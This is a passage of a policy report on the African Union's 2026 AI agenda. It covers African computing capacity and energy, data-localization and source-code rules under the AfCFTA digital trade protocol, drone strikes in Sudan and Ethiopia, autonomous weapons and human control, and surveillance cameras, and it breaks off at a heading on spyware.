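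The Council's 2025 request was already fairly narrow, since it singled out ethnic and religious campaigns. A broader mandate to detect "disinformation" would be easier to abuse, because governments would argue over what was true. The monitoring should also cover officials and state media, as the Council's March 2026 request on threats to women implies. Incitement from a minister is likely to be more dangerous than the same words from an anonymous account, and a national monitoring unit is unlikely to report it.

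## Whether Africa can control the AI it uses

The ministers asked for "AI sovereignty in the entire AI ecosystem", a goal that Morocco and Algeria had promoted. No country has sovereignty over the entire ecosystem. American companies design the leading AI chips but rely on a Taiwanese firm to manufacture most of them, and that firm relies on Dutch machines. African governments therefore have to decide which parts they need to control and which they can safely buy.

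### What control would mean at each layer

| Layer | What control would mean | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Enough reliable power where the computers are | African governments and utilities, many of them short of supply |
| Chips | Making them, or having several suppliers to choose from | Foreign companies, above all Nvidia |
| Data centres | Deciding who may use the machines and under whose law | African operators and foreign cloud companies |
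| Models | Running, testing and changing them without the developer's permission | Mostly American and Chinese developers |
| Data | Deciding who may collect, copy and use it | African governments and firms, and foreign platforms |
| Applications | Choosing what the software does and being able to replace it | Whoever writes the purchase contract |

African governments have authority over their countries' electricity, but many countries do not have enough. The Institute for Security Studies, citing the International Energy Agency, puts Africa's share of world generation at 3%. South Africa and North Africa account for 65% of the continent's power system but less than 20% of its people. The usual estimate is that about 600 million Africans have no electricity, which is closer to 40% of the population than to Dersso and Habu's "nearly half".

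The institute also says that large language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts each, and that African power systems cannot reliably supply this. That is true of many national grids but not of the continent as a whole. IntelliNews' *Africa’s data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities* puts Africa's 2025 electricity demand at 1,028 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of about 117,000 megawatts. A 100-megawatt data centre would use less than a thousandth of that. The difficulty is finding a site with steady power that nobody else needs more.

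Chips are the hardest layer to control. No African country makes advanced AI chips, and a factory for them would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even buying them is expensive. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, costs as much as 75% of annual GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal, according to GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*.

Africa's data centres and networks have a mix of African and foreign owners, so a server located in Africa can still be under foreign management. *AI in Africa* (2024), a study by the South African consultancy Genesis Analytics, lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google data centres in South Africa and undersea cables backed by Google and Meta. It also includes an estimate that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks.

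### Where the figure of 1% comes from

Amani Africa's preview of the meeting said, without giving a source, that Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. The figure probably comes from a statistic about all data centres, including those that store files and run websites. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that Africa had less than 1% of the world's data centres in 2024.

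Obinna Isiadinso of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, put Africa's installed data-centre capacity at about 500 megawatts, or 1% of the world's. The Guardian Nigeria quoted him in an article titled *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*, whose headline writer changed the share of data-centre capacity to a share of "compute power". The newspaper also gives a world total of 122,000 megawatts, which would make Africa's share 0.4%.

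Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics estimates that Africa has about 0.2% of the world's AI computing, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) reports that Zibi counts 500 to 600 megawatts of live data-centre capacity. *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) cites an industry association's estimate that Africa has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) gives 2% of data centres, which may be a count of buildings regardless of size.

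| What is measured | Africa's share of the world | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing | 0.2% | Zibi, in The Guardian Nigeria |
| Use of public cloud services | 0.3% | Zibi, in The Guardian Nigeria |
| Data-centre capacity | 0.4% to 1% | The Guardian Nigeria, Mzekandaba |
| Data centres | 2% | Tombe and Kilungu |
| Electricity generation | 3% | Institute for Security Studies |

If Zibi is right, Africa has about a fifth of the AI computing that Amani Africa said it has. Africa's share of global capacity could stay small even as the continent builds quickly, because the rest of the world is building too. Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity*, reports a forecast that African capacity will triple to about 1,200 megawatts by 2030.

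According to the World Economic Forum, many African data-centre operators have racks they cannot fill because they are unsure of demand and GPUs are expensive. Building more data centres may therefore not be the most urgent need.

### Electricity and water for Dakhla

Morocco's planned 500 megawatts of data centres at Dakhla, a programme called Digital Igoudar, would roughly double the capacity now running in Africa. Afeznaoui reports that two ministries, the regional authorities, a state investment fund and the public financial group CDG signed an agreement in April 2026 to coordinate the work. Afeznaoui does not say how much of the capacity would go to the sovereign part of the programme.

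A site drawing 500 megawatts continuously would use about 4.4 TWh a year (500 MW × 8,760 hours). Morocco's electricity supply in the mid-2020s was roughly 45 TWh a year, so one programme would use about a tenth of it. The actual share would depend on how heavily the computers are used and whether the 500 megawatts include cooling.

| Assumption | Use in a year | Share of Morocco's supply | Share of Africa's demand |
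|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, cooling included | 4.4 TWh | 10% | 0.4% |
| 60% load, cooling included | 2.6 TWh | 6% | 0.3% |
| Full load, with 30% more for cooling and other equipment | 5.7 TWh | 13% | 0.6% |

The Moroccan government calls the data centres green, which presumably means wind and solar power. If wind turbines at Dakhla averaged half their maximum output, a full site would need 1,000 megawatts of capacity, plus batteries or a grid connection for calm hours.

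The same 4.4 TWh would supply nearly nine million households using 500 kilowatt-hours a year, enough for lights, phones, a television and a fan. But cancelling Dakhla would not connect those households, because most Africans without electricity live far from Morocco and many lack power lines as well as power stations. Supporters of data centres argue that a large, steady customer makes new power plants easier to finance. NJ Ayuk, an energy-industry lobbyist quoted by IntelliNews, says that digital infrastructure can strengthen grids if governments get the rules right. That is plausible where the developer pays for new supply, but a data centre that joins an overloaded grid without adding supply will cause more power cuts for other customers.

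Dersso and Habu want the AU to examine water as well as energy, but they give no figures for either. Water use depends heavily on the cooling system. If a site evaporated one litre for each kilowatt-hour, using 4.4 TWh a year would take about 12 million litres a day, enough for 240,000 people at 50 litres each. Dakhla is on a desert coast, so engineers would probably choose sealed cooling systems or seawater, and sealed systems tend to use more electricity in hot weather. A government could require developers to publish water and energy figures before it approves a site. The Council could have recommended this in the paragraph where it called for more computing power.

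### The forecast of $2.9 to $4.8 trillion

Amani Africa's preview and the later article by Dersso and Habu repeat a projection that AI will add between $2.9 trillion and $4.8 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. The two figures appear to come from separate calculations of different things.

The lower figure is from the consultancy Genesis Analytics. It combined estimates by the consulting firms PwC and McKinsey to value AI worldwide at $16.5 trillion a year, then multiplied that by Africa's 2.5% share of world GDP to get about $0.4 trillion a year. Over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, that adds up to $2.9 trillion, so the figure seems to be a cumulative total, not an annual gain.

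The method assumes that Africa benefits from AI in proportion to the size of its economy, although the continent accounts for only 0.3% of public cloud use. It also treats the full $16.5 trillion as if the world were already earning it in 2024, but PwC estimated AI's impact by 2030. PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* warns that the results are not a growth prediction.

The upper figure matches a forecast for the world AI market. In April 2025 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projected that this market would reach $4.8 trillion by 2033, according to UN Geneva's *AI’s $4.8 trillion future* (2025). The market sizes in UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) measure sales revenue and come from online market research. Nobody who repeats the range gives a separate African source for it, so a mix-up is by far the most likely explanation. If so, the upper figure measures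 the wrong quantity, for the wrong continent and year.

By September 2025 the two numbers had become a range. Munga and Quansah give it as "$2.9 to 4.8 billion", with no visible source and with "billion" presumably a misprint for "trillion". Qubit Hub's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* then credits the Carnegie Endowment with a range in trillions. It adds that AI would lift nearly 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. Both of these figures come from Genesis Analytics.

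The range also looks too high beside other estimates. McKinsey's *Leading, not lagging* estimates the global gain from generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. A study by the consulting firm Bazara Tech, summarized by eTrade for all, finds that AI could add up to $1 trillion to African GDP by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's current output. That scenario is optimistic because it assumes that AI spreads widely. The ministers left all these figures out of the communiqué, and a finance ministry considering a data centre should not rely on the $4.8 trillion figure.

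### Data localization

The ministers backed data localization in paragraph 10 but did not say which data a law should keep in the country. The law could cover only sensitive records, such as health files, or nearly all data.

The case for localization is strongest in security. If a foreign company holds a country's police or early-warning data abroad, a foreign government may be able to obtain it, and a dispute could cut off the country's access. Localization might also bring business to local data centres, which have empty racks. Governments increasingly use limits on data transfers to protect young digital industries or to induce foreign companies to invest, according to The Commonwealth (2023).

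Localization would raise costs for other businesses. A small company selling in ten African countries might need servers in all ten, or have to leave some of those markets. Africa Digital Rights Hub's *African Continental Free Trade Area Report* (2024) calls cross-border data transfers, which localization restricts, the "lifeblood of the digital economy". In a survey of 31 African firms, ODI's *E-commerce in preferential trade agreements* found that 61% stored their data in the cloud and 38% on servers in their own country. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a strict law would force many firms to move their data. These sources do not show how much investment localization has attracted in Africa, so the industrial argument remains unproven.

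Storing data in Africa does not guarantee control over it either, because US authorities can order an American company to hand over data it holds on a server abroad. Encrypting the data with keys that only its African owner holds would do more to keep it private. Storing data locally also makes it easier for the country's own police to seize, which matters where the government is the threat.

The AU has already adopted a treaty against forced localization. In February 2024, its Assembly adopted the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), a trade agreement that 54 AU states have signed. Article 22 of the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* bars governments from requiring companies from other member states "to use or locate computing facilities in their territories" as a condition of doing business. Article 20 requires governments to let those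 companies transfer data across borders.

Both articles have exceptions for legitimate public policy and essential security interests. A government that uses one must not discriminate arbitrarily, use the exception as cover for protecting its own firms, or restrict trade more than necessary. A rule that intelligence files stay in the country would probably qualify, but a rule meant to bring business to a local company's data centre probably would not. Yet helping local industry is what the ministers meant by "digital catchup".

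The two texts conflict less if governments use incentives. The ministers endorsed policies that "support" localization, and Article 22 also directs states to support the use of computing facilities within the trade area. Tax relief for a data centre would therefore be easier to defend than a legal requirement to use it. Governments could also let data move freely among African states while limiting transfers out of the continent. This looks compatible with Article 20, because the protocol's annex defines cross-border transfers as those between member states. It is less clear whether Article 22 would let governments require companies to keep their servers somewhere in Africa.

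### Disclosure of source code

A government that sees a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, can look for security holes and hidden ways in, or check whether it treats some applicants unfairly. A buyer with the code and the right to use it can also keep the software running if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws.

Companies fear that officials will leak their code to competitors, and some might leave a small market rather than disclose it. Disclosure also achieves little unless the regulator has enough people who can read the code. A regulator with two programmers, for example, could not audit a large system every time the supplier updated it.

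Source code is less informative for AI than for ordinary software. A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the program that runs them may be short and already public. An auditor needs to test such a system to judge it, preferably with access to the weights and a description of the training data, but the ministers asked only for the source code.

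Article 24 of the protocol bars governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code" as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member state. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. It does not mention model weights, so a government could argue that it may demand those, although a company would surely contest this.

Regulators and courts can still obtain code for a specific investigation or audit, or for public-interest reasons. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025) lists these reasons, including public safety, essential security, critical infrastructure, fraud and unjustified discrimination. An authority must protect the code from leaks and tell the company its decision within three months of receiving the code. It loses access if it fails to protect the code adequately or to show that it can handle cyber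 incidents.

The Conversation's *Digital trade protocol for Africa* warns that the ban may make AI harder to regulate and hold back technology transfers that would help local start-ups. The first worry now seems overstated, because the annex gives regulators fairly broad grounds for an audit. AfriSIG's *Aligning the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol with Africa's Data Justice Agenda* judged that an annex could deal with the ban "adequately, albeit not optimally". The second worry is stronger, because the annex lets an official inspect code to protect the public but not pass it to a local company to help it catch up.

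### Technology transfer

A foreign supplier could transfer technology by training local engineers, licensing a design or forming a joint company with a local partner. If the transfer works, local staff can repair and adapt the system after the supplier leaves. For an early-warning office, that ability could be worth more than owning the building that houses the servers.

The trade protocol does not prevent this, and its annex on rules of origin encourages states to foster transfers of technology and know-how between foreign and African-owned companies. But encouragement gives a supplier no reason to share valuable technology or know-how. A government that makes transfer compulsory may pay more, receive an old version, or lose the supplier to a larger market. Several governments buying together would have more bargaining power than one.

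Existing programmes mostly teach people to use technology. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) describes a partnership with Google to train 7,500 small businesses in 19 countries in digital trade, cloud services and AI for productivity. This could raise their sales, but learning to use AI tools does not prepare people to maintain them. Google's AI research centre in Accra, which Genesis Analytics lists, comes closer to building those skills, because researchers there can later take their experience to an African employer.

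People trained in AI need employers. Genesis Analytics found that weak local demand was a major problem and warned that advanced training alone would prolong the brain drain. A government that wants to keep skilled workers should probably pay for jobs and projects as well as courses.

### Whom the trade protocol binds

The protocol is not yet binding because it needs 22 ratifications to take effect, and the AU's treaty register still gave no date of entry into force in early December 2026, according to Chitongo (2026), in *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*. In July the trade area's secretariat was still urging states to ratify. Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026) reported in September that officials hoped Ghana and Kenya would help secure the first ratifications of the area's key protocols. Once the digital protocol takes effect, members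 will have five years to align their laws with it.

The articles also protect only people and companies of one member state that do business in another and have substantial operations in a member state. A California company with no African subsidiary could not rely on them. A California company's Kenyan subsidiary might be able to in Nigeria, because the definition of who is covered, unlike the separate one for "African-owned" enterprises, does not require African owners.

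Article 3 excludes government procurement and information that a state holds or has others process for it. An interior ministry could therefore require its supplier to keep police records in the country and hand over source code. The AU Commission, which is not a member state, could write similar terms into its contracts for early-warning software. The protocol and paragraph 10 thus conflict over rules for private business, but hardly at all over the systems that most concern the Council.

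The ministers did not mention the protocol, though Nigeria, a Council member, is a "co-champion" of it and has therefore backed both texts. The trade and foreign ministries of each member state will have to settle what "data localization" means before African negotiators can defend it abroad.

### The missing fund and the first chips

In April 2025 a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Forty-nine African countries endorsed it, as did the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development. The declaration announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and an Africa AI Council. Five months later, Munga and Quansah wrote that details of the fund were "yet to emerge".

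A year after Kigali, the ministers asked the Commission to speed up the creation of an "African Fund for AI". They did not say whether this was the continental fund planned in the Declaration. Bourita apparently thought it was, since he told the meeting that the Declaration and its planned fund showed progress on the ministers' proposals of March 2025.

It is also hard to tell what the $60 billion fund could buy, because nobody has said who is contributing. Genesis Analytics estimated that Africa needs roughly $4 billion to $7 billion of investment in skills, data and computing. A fund more than eight times the upper estimate would have to pay for much more, perhaps power stations and large commercial data centres, or count private money that companies would have spent anyway.

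Private companies have moved faster. Cassava Technologies, an African company, planned to invest up to $720 million in "AI factories" with Nvidia. CIO Africa's *Inside Africa’s push to bring the AI era home* reports that the first phase brought more than 3,000 Nvidia GPUs to South Africa in 2025, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow. This gives Africa more control, because an African company decides who can rent the machines. But Cassava still has to buy the next generation of chips from Nvidia, and the US government can restrict their export.

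### Building a model or running someone else's

Three thousand GPUs are enough to train a large language model, which is more than the talk of dependence might suggest. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 3,000 of them would finish in about two months.

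This assumes recent chips, fast connections between them and no failed runs, and it leaves out the cost of collecting the text and hiring the team. The resulting model would also be about the same size as ones that companies already give away. Training one from scratch makes sense mainly as a way to acquire skills, or if nobody else's model can be trusted for the job. Keeping up with the most capable models would take far more computing, year after year.

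Most African users could instead run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a single large GPU. An early-warning office could run such a model on its own server without an internet connection. The developer would not see the office's questions and could not switch the copy off.

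The office could also train it further on local material, which is the most practical route to models in African languages. In the hate-speech tests from *AfroXLMR-Social*, extra training helped a lot in Yoruba but not in Somali. Those tests cover only one narrow task, and a model that does well on them might still summarize a Hausa radio broadcast badly.

Good text and recordings in African languages are scarcer than models. Munga and Quansah cite a participant who says the Nigerian government is working with universities and companies on a language model for five local languages. Tombe and Kilungu report that the Masakhane African Languages AI Hub, which receives money from Google, aims to extend AI to more than 40 African languages. If the hub's data are open, African developers can keep using them even if Google stops paying for more.

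Even with an open-weight model, the office needs foreign chips, spare parts, and electricity that doesn't fail during a crisis. It relies on the developer for newer versions, and the licence may limit some uses. The model also reflects the gaps and political slant in training data that the office did not choose, and nobody can reliably find a hidden flaw by inspecting billions of weights. A closed model from a foreign company may perform better, but the office would then depend on that company every day.

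The choice can differ from task to task. The Commission could use a foreign chatbot to draft a press release and keep reports from informants on its own machine. For any system it would need during a war, it could withhold the final payment until its own staff have run the software for a week with the supplier disconnected.

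## Armed drones, autonomous weapons and state surveillance

Amani Africa criticized the ministers for endorsing meaningful human control without dealing with the weapons already changing African wars. People probably chose the targets in nearly all the drone strikes recorded in Africa, so a rule that only required a human decision would not have prevented those strikes.

### Who finds the target and who decides to attack

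| Type of weapon | Who finds the target | Who decides to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person watching video | A person |
| Weapon with AI-assisted targeting | Software suggests or tracks it | A person, who may rely heavily on the software |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software, after a person has switched it on |

The same aircraft can fall into more than one row. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, Africa's most popular combat drone, can fly a route by itself, but its crew watch the video and release the weapon. Tombe and Kilungu call it semi-autonomous, which is a fair description of how it flies but could mislead readers about who controls its weapons. A loitering munition is a small drone that circles, then dives into its target and explodes. An operator can steer some models until impact, while others can also search for a target by themselves. A software update could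 turn one kind into the other without changing how the drone looks.

### Drone strikes in African wars

The first confirmed drone strike in Africa was in June 2011, when a US drone attacked a convoy carrying two leaders of al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* counts at least 900 strikes in 15 countries from then until early 2025, more than half of them in 2024. The center, part of the US Defense Department, also finds that at least 31 African countries have acquired military drones, including small ones that only carry cameras. Turkey is the main supplier.

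The war in Libya did much to create this demand. In 2020, TB2 drones helped the government in Tripoli push back the rival Libyan National Army, and other governments saw that they could get a small air force fairly cheaply. The drones did not win the war for Tripoli, because the rival army also had drones and foreign backers, and Libya stayed divided.

The best recent figures for Sudan are in ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) and allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026), which reports the UN Human Rights Office's findings. The Soufan Center (2026) gives a count of American strikes in Somalia, and Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* gives ACLED's count of strikes by an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel.

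| Place and period | Attacks | Deaths | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 African countries, 2024 | 484 | 1,176 "casualties" | Drone strikes by all sides |
| Sudan, 2025 | 515 | At least 2,670 | Drone strikes; fighters and civilians |
| Sudan, January to October 2026 | No total | Over 1,630 | Civilians killed by drones, confirmed cases only |
| Somalia, 2025 | 126 | No total | US air strikes, with or without drones |
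| Burkina Faso and Mali, 2023 to early 2026 | At least 69 | No total | Drone strikes by one armed group |

The UN office counts only civilians whose deaths it has confirmed, so the two Sudanese death tolls cannot show whether the killing rose or fell. Drones caused almost three quarters of the civilian deaths it confirmed in 2026. In the first half of the year it documented 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. In just over two weeks from 20 October, 29 strikes attributed to the Rapid Support Forces, the army's main opponent, hit power and fuel sites in 11 states. Blackouts then interrupted dialysis and surgery far from the front.

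Drone strikes in Sudan have also become deadlier. ACLED reports that deaths rose by nearly 600% in 2025 and strikes by 81%, which implies that deaths per strike rose from about 1.3 to 5.2. The Sudanese army carried out more than 90% of recorded drone strikes until early 2025, but the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have since acquired more long-range aircraft. ACLED names Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey as suppliers of drone technology to the army, and the United Arab Emirates as the supplier to the RSF. The Emirates denies arming either side.

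In the Sahel, armies have used Turkish drones to hold or retake territory, while armed groups have fitted cheap commercial drones with home-made bombs. ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a Council member, had more air and drone strikes in February 2026 than in any other month on record, according to ACLED's *Africa Overview* (2026). One strike killed the military spokesman of the M23 rebels.

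All these counts leave out strikes that nobody reported. They are also less independent of one another than they look, because two lists that agree on a figure may have taken it from the same source. Drone Wars UK, a British research group, publishes a sourced list of strikes. Its entry for a September 2023 attack in Ethiopia's Amhara region gives "as many as 30" deaths and cites the BBC and ACLED.

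### Ethiopia's drone strikes and internet shutdowns

Ethiopia, which chaired the April meeting, has fought several armed groups at home, so its government has serious security reasons to use drones. During the Tigray war of 2020 to 2022, Tigrayan forces advanced to within 200 km of Addis Ababa. Drones helped the army drive them back, and the war ended in a negotiated ceasefire. The army has been fighting the Fano militias in Amhara since 2023.

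The army chief, Berhanu Jula, defended the strikes in an interview that year. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopian Army Kills Around 40 Allies in Amhara Drone Strike*, he compared drones to Kalashnikovs and said the army used them on "collective targets", meaning places where many enemy fighters had gathered. He also warned civilians to avoid armed groups. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on a gathering of fighters, but the attacker must distinguish them from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military gain. A warning to keep away does not remove either duty, and people in a contested village may have nowhere else to go.

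In April 2025 a strike in the Amhara town of Gedeb reportedly killed more than 100 people. The head of the local administration said it targeted Fano fighters, not civilians, according to ACLED (2025). By the end of that month ACLED had recorded 73 air and drone strikes in Amhara since the conflict began, but 30 of those records relied only on pro-Fano sources. In an earlier DW report, ACLED counted 54 air strikes and about 449 deaths, while an Amhara diaspora association claimed at least 125 strikes and 754 deaths. The association is an advocacy group, but ACLED also thought its own figure was probably too low.

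Ethiopia's state-appointed human rights commission documented civilian deaths from drone strikes in Amhara in 2023, VOA reported, but its report for 2024–25, a period that included the Gedeb strike, did not mention air or drone attacks. Ethiopia Observer's *EHRC questions drone strikes in report* says the commission's new head, Berhanu Adelo, told journalists that it had received only two reports of drone strikes and found neither credible. Berhanu had replaced a commissioner whose institution Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed accused of being "hostage to foreigners", and two senior colleagues resigned within months. He may have been right about the two reports, but local officials had not disputed the army's use of drones in earlier attacks, although they denied that innocent people had died.

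Internet shutdowns make these disputes harder to settle. VOA reported that the internet was down across Amhara during the 2023 fighting, and most of Tigray was offline for much of its war. Abiy defended shutdowns in 2019, saying the government would cut access to save lives and that the internet was "not water or air". Armed groups use phones to organize and spread incitement, but a shutdown also stops families from calling for help and witnesses from sending pictures, while fighters may still have radios.

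In February 2026, two months before the AI meeting, the chairperson of the AU Commission offered to mediate between Ethiopia's federal government and Tigray. The government reportedly refused, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Ethiopia on the Brink*.

Fighting in northern Ethiopia escalated after the meeting. In August, a hospital in Mekelle, the Tigrayan capital, received 13 casualties from a strike that Tigray's authorities blamed on the federal government, according to allAfrica's *Drone Strikes in Two Locations in Mekelle* (2026). allAfrica's *Drone Strikes Kill Civilians Including IDPs in Tigray's Shiraro and Adwa* (2026) reports that nine people died at a camp for the displaced in early October. Later that month, a drone killed 12 people who were picking up sorghum spilled from a truck hit the night before, according to Anadolu's *Drone strike kills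 12 civilians collecting grain in Ethiopia’s Tigray region*. These accounts come largely from residents, local authorities and hospitals, but ACLED also recorded the attack on the people collecting grain.

### The evidence that AI chose targets

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people in Africa concerns Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the Libyan arms embargo reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition, had hunted down retreating forces during the fighting around Tripoli a year earlier. The panel added that the operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link.

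Tombe and Kilungu cite the report as one of the first documented uses of such weapons in Africa and call the Kargu-2 "fully autonomous". The panel's evidence is weaker than that description suggests. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating alone, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. Wreckage can show which model crashed, but usually not whether a person or the drone chose the target. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. That could mean approving an attack on one particular truck or starting a search for any truck, so the statement does not establish whether a person chose each target.

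There is even less public evidence from the other wars. The Africa Center reports that the Rapid Support Forces have "swarming loitering munitions of unknown origin", but people can launch many drones at once that don't coordinate with each other. Strike counts also do not include what software the drones were running.

AI-assisted tracking is more likely to have occurred. Commercial camera drones have been able to follow a moving person or car for about a decade, and armed groups buy commercial drones. But following a vehicle the operator has picked is very different from deciding which vehicle to attack.

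Defences against drones may still cause autonomous weapons to spread. The Africa Center urges African armies to acquire jammers, which cut the link between a drone and its pilot. In Ukraine, manufacturers have responded to jamming with drones that can finish an attack after losing the link. If the parts become cheap, Sudan's two sides would have an obvious reason to buy them. An African rule on autonomous weapons would therefore be easier to agree on now than after several armies rely on them.

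### What meaningful human control could require

On 15 January 2026 an Ethiopian drone strike killed about 40 pro-government fighters in Amhara, a nurse and a local official told the news agency AFP. The official said the drone had hovered for some time over a well-known camp militia members had used for six years, and that army officers later admitted a mistake. An army spokesperson said the army had received no information about the strike. If the official's account is right, the drone's crew attacked the wrong people despite having plenty of time to observe them.

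Human control therefore does little unless the person pressing the button has accurate information, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse. Someone must also be answerable afterwards. An army using remotely piloted drones could, without advanced technology, keep an up-to-date map of schools, markets, camps and its own positions, have a second officer check the target against it, and store the video for investigators.

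For AI-assisted targeting, the officer should also know how often the software is wrong in that kind of terrain and see the original video as well as the software's conclusion. Workload matters too, because an officer who has to judge 120 suggested targets in a four-hour shift has two minutes for each, including those that need a phone call to someone on the ground. If the records show that officers almost never reject a suggestion, the approval has probably become a formality.

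People have to exercise most of their control over an autonomous weapon before launch. A munition that flies for half an hour at 70 km/h can attack a target 35 km away, where conditions may have changed since the commander approved the mission. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets over a military base might meet these conditions, but a drone sent to find "fighters" in a town would not.

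Some military planners argue that a machine could be more accurate than a frightened or exhausted soldier, and that rules should judge weapons by their results. Machines may prove more accurate at identifying recognizable objects such as tanks. The argument is much less convincing in African conflicts where fighters wear no uniform, because camera footage often can't show whether a man with a rifle is a militia member, a herder or a village guard.

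The African Union Peace and Security Council did not specify in April 2026 which decisions a person must make. The humanitarian law it cited already bound its members' armies.

### African states in the UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The expert group there works by consensus, so one government can block a ban that all the others want. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 by 166 votes to 3. Tombe and Kilungu see growing support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026.

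African governments were early supporters of binding rules. In 2018 the African Group, which speaks for the continent's states in UN forums, told the Geneva meeting that weapons outside human control should be banned. ECOWAS states called for a legally binding treaty at a conference in Freetown in April 2024, and Algeria has separately asked the UN Security Council for binding rules on military AI. Four ECOWAS members, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, sat on the African Union Council in April 2026. The ministers could have repeated the Freetown call without asking those four to take a new position.

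AI-assisted targeting mostly falls under a separate process. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain as a whole. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to report in 2025. It bans nothing and, like most General Assembly resolutions, is not binding. It is still useful to a small state because it covers software that recommends targets or analyses intelligence, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out.

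Neither process was set up for remotely piloted drones, which cause most of the recorded harm in Africa. The existing law of armed conflict already covers these drones, and the main problem is that armies break it or fail to investigate violations. Even a fully successful treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not prevent further drone strikes like those on markets in Sudan.

Tombe and Kilungu recommend that the AU itself take part in the UN talks on lethal weapons. They say African policymakers are worried about these weapons but mostly discuss them in private. A public AU position would help small delegations that cannot send an expert to every session. However, the common position the Council requested was still unfinished in April.

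### City cameras and facial recognition

Governments usually use surveillance technology on people in their own territory, including in peacetime. Not all of it uses AI. An ordinary street camera only records, while facial recognition software compares the faces in the footage with a database. Spyware breaks into a phone and copies messages, usually without AI.

Camera recordings can help a police force with few detectives trace a getaway car or check an alibi, and they can also expose abuse by the police. Kenya installed a camera network in Nairobi and Mombasa after al-Shabaab killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping mall in 2013. In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni demanded cameras after gunmen murdered a senior police officer in 2017.

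Evidence that cameras reduce crime is weaker. Huawei, which supplied the Kenyan system, claimed that crime fell by 46% in the areas it covered in 2015. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, compared this claim with Kenyan police statistics. The police had recorded a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed. These figures cannot show what would have happened without cameras, and people may report more crimes if they expect the police to act. A 2019 review by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, covering 40 years of research, found that cameras reduced crime by about 13% on average but had no clear effect on violent crime. Most of the studies were British or American.

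Uganda shows how surveillance cameras can be used for political ends. Its police bought a $126 million camera network with facial recognition from Huawei. In November 2020, the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate, set off protests in which more than 50 people died. The police later said they had used the cameras to track down suspects. Some of them may have been violent, but the system could just as easily identify someone who had only stood in the crowd.

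Facial recognition can also identify the wrong person. The US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many were more likely to mistake one person for another if both were from East or West Africa than if both were from Eastern Europe. Current systems are more accurate, but a police force should still test its own system on local faces and never arrest anyone on a match alone.

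### Spyware and Ethiopia's "data-driven systems"

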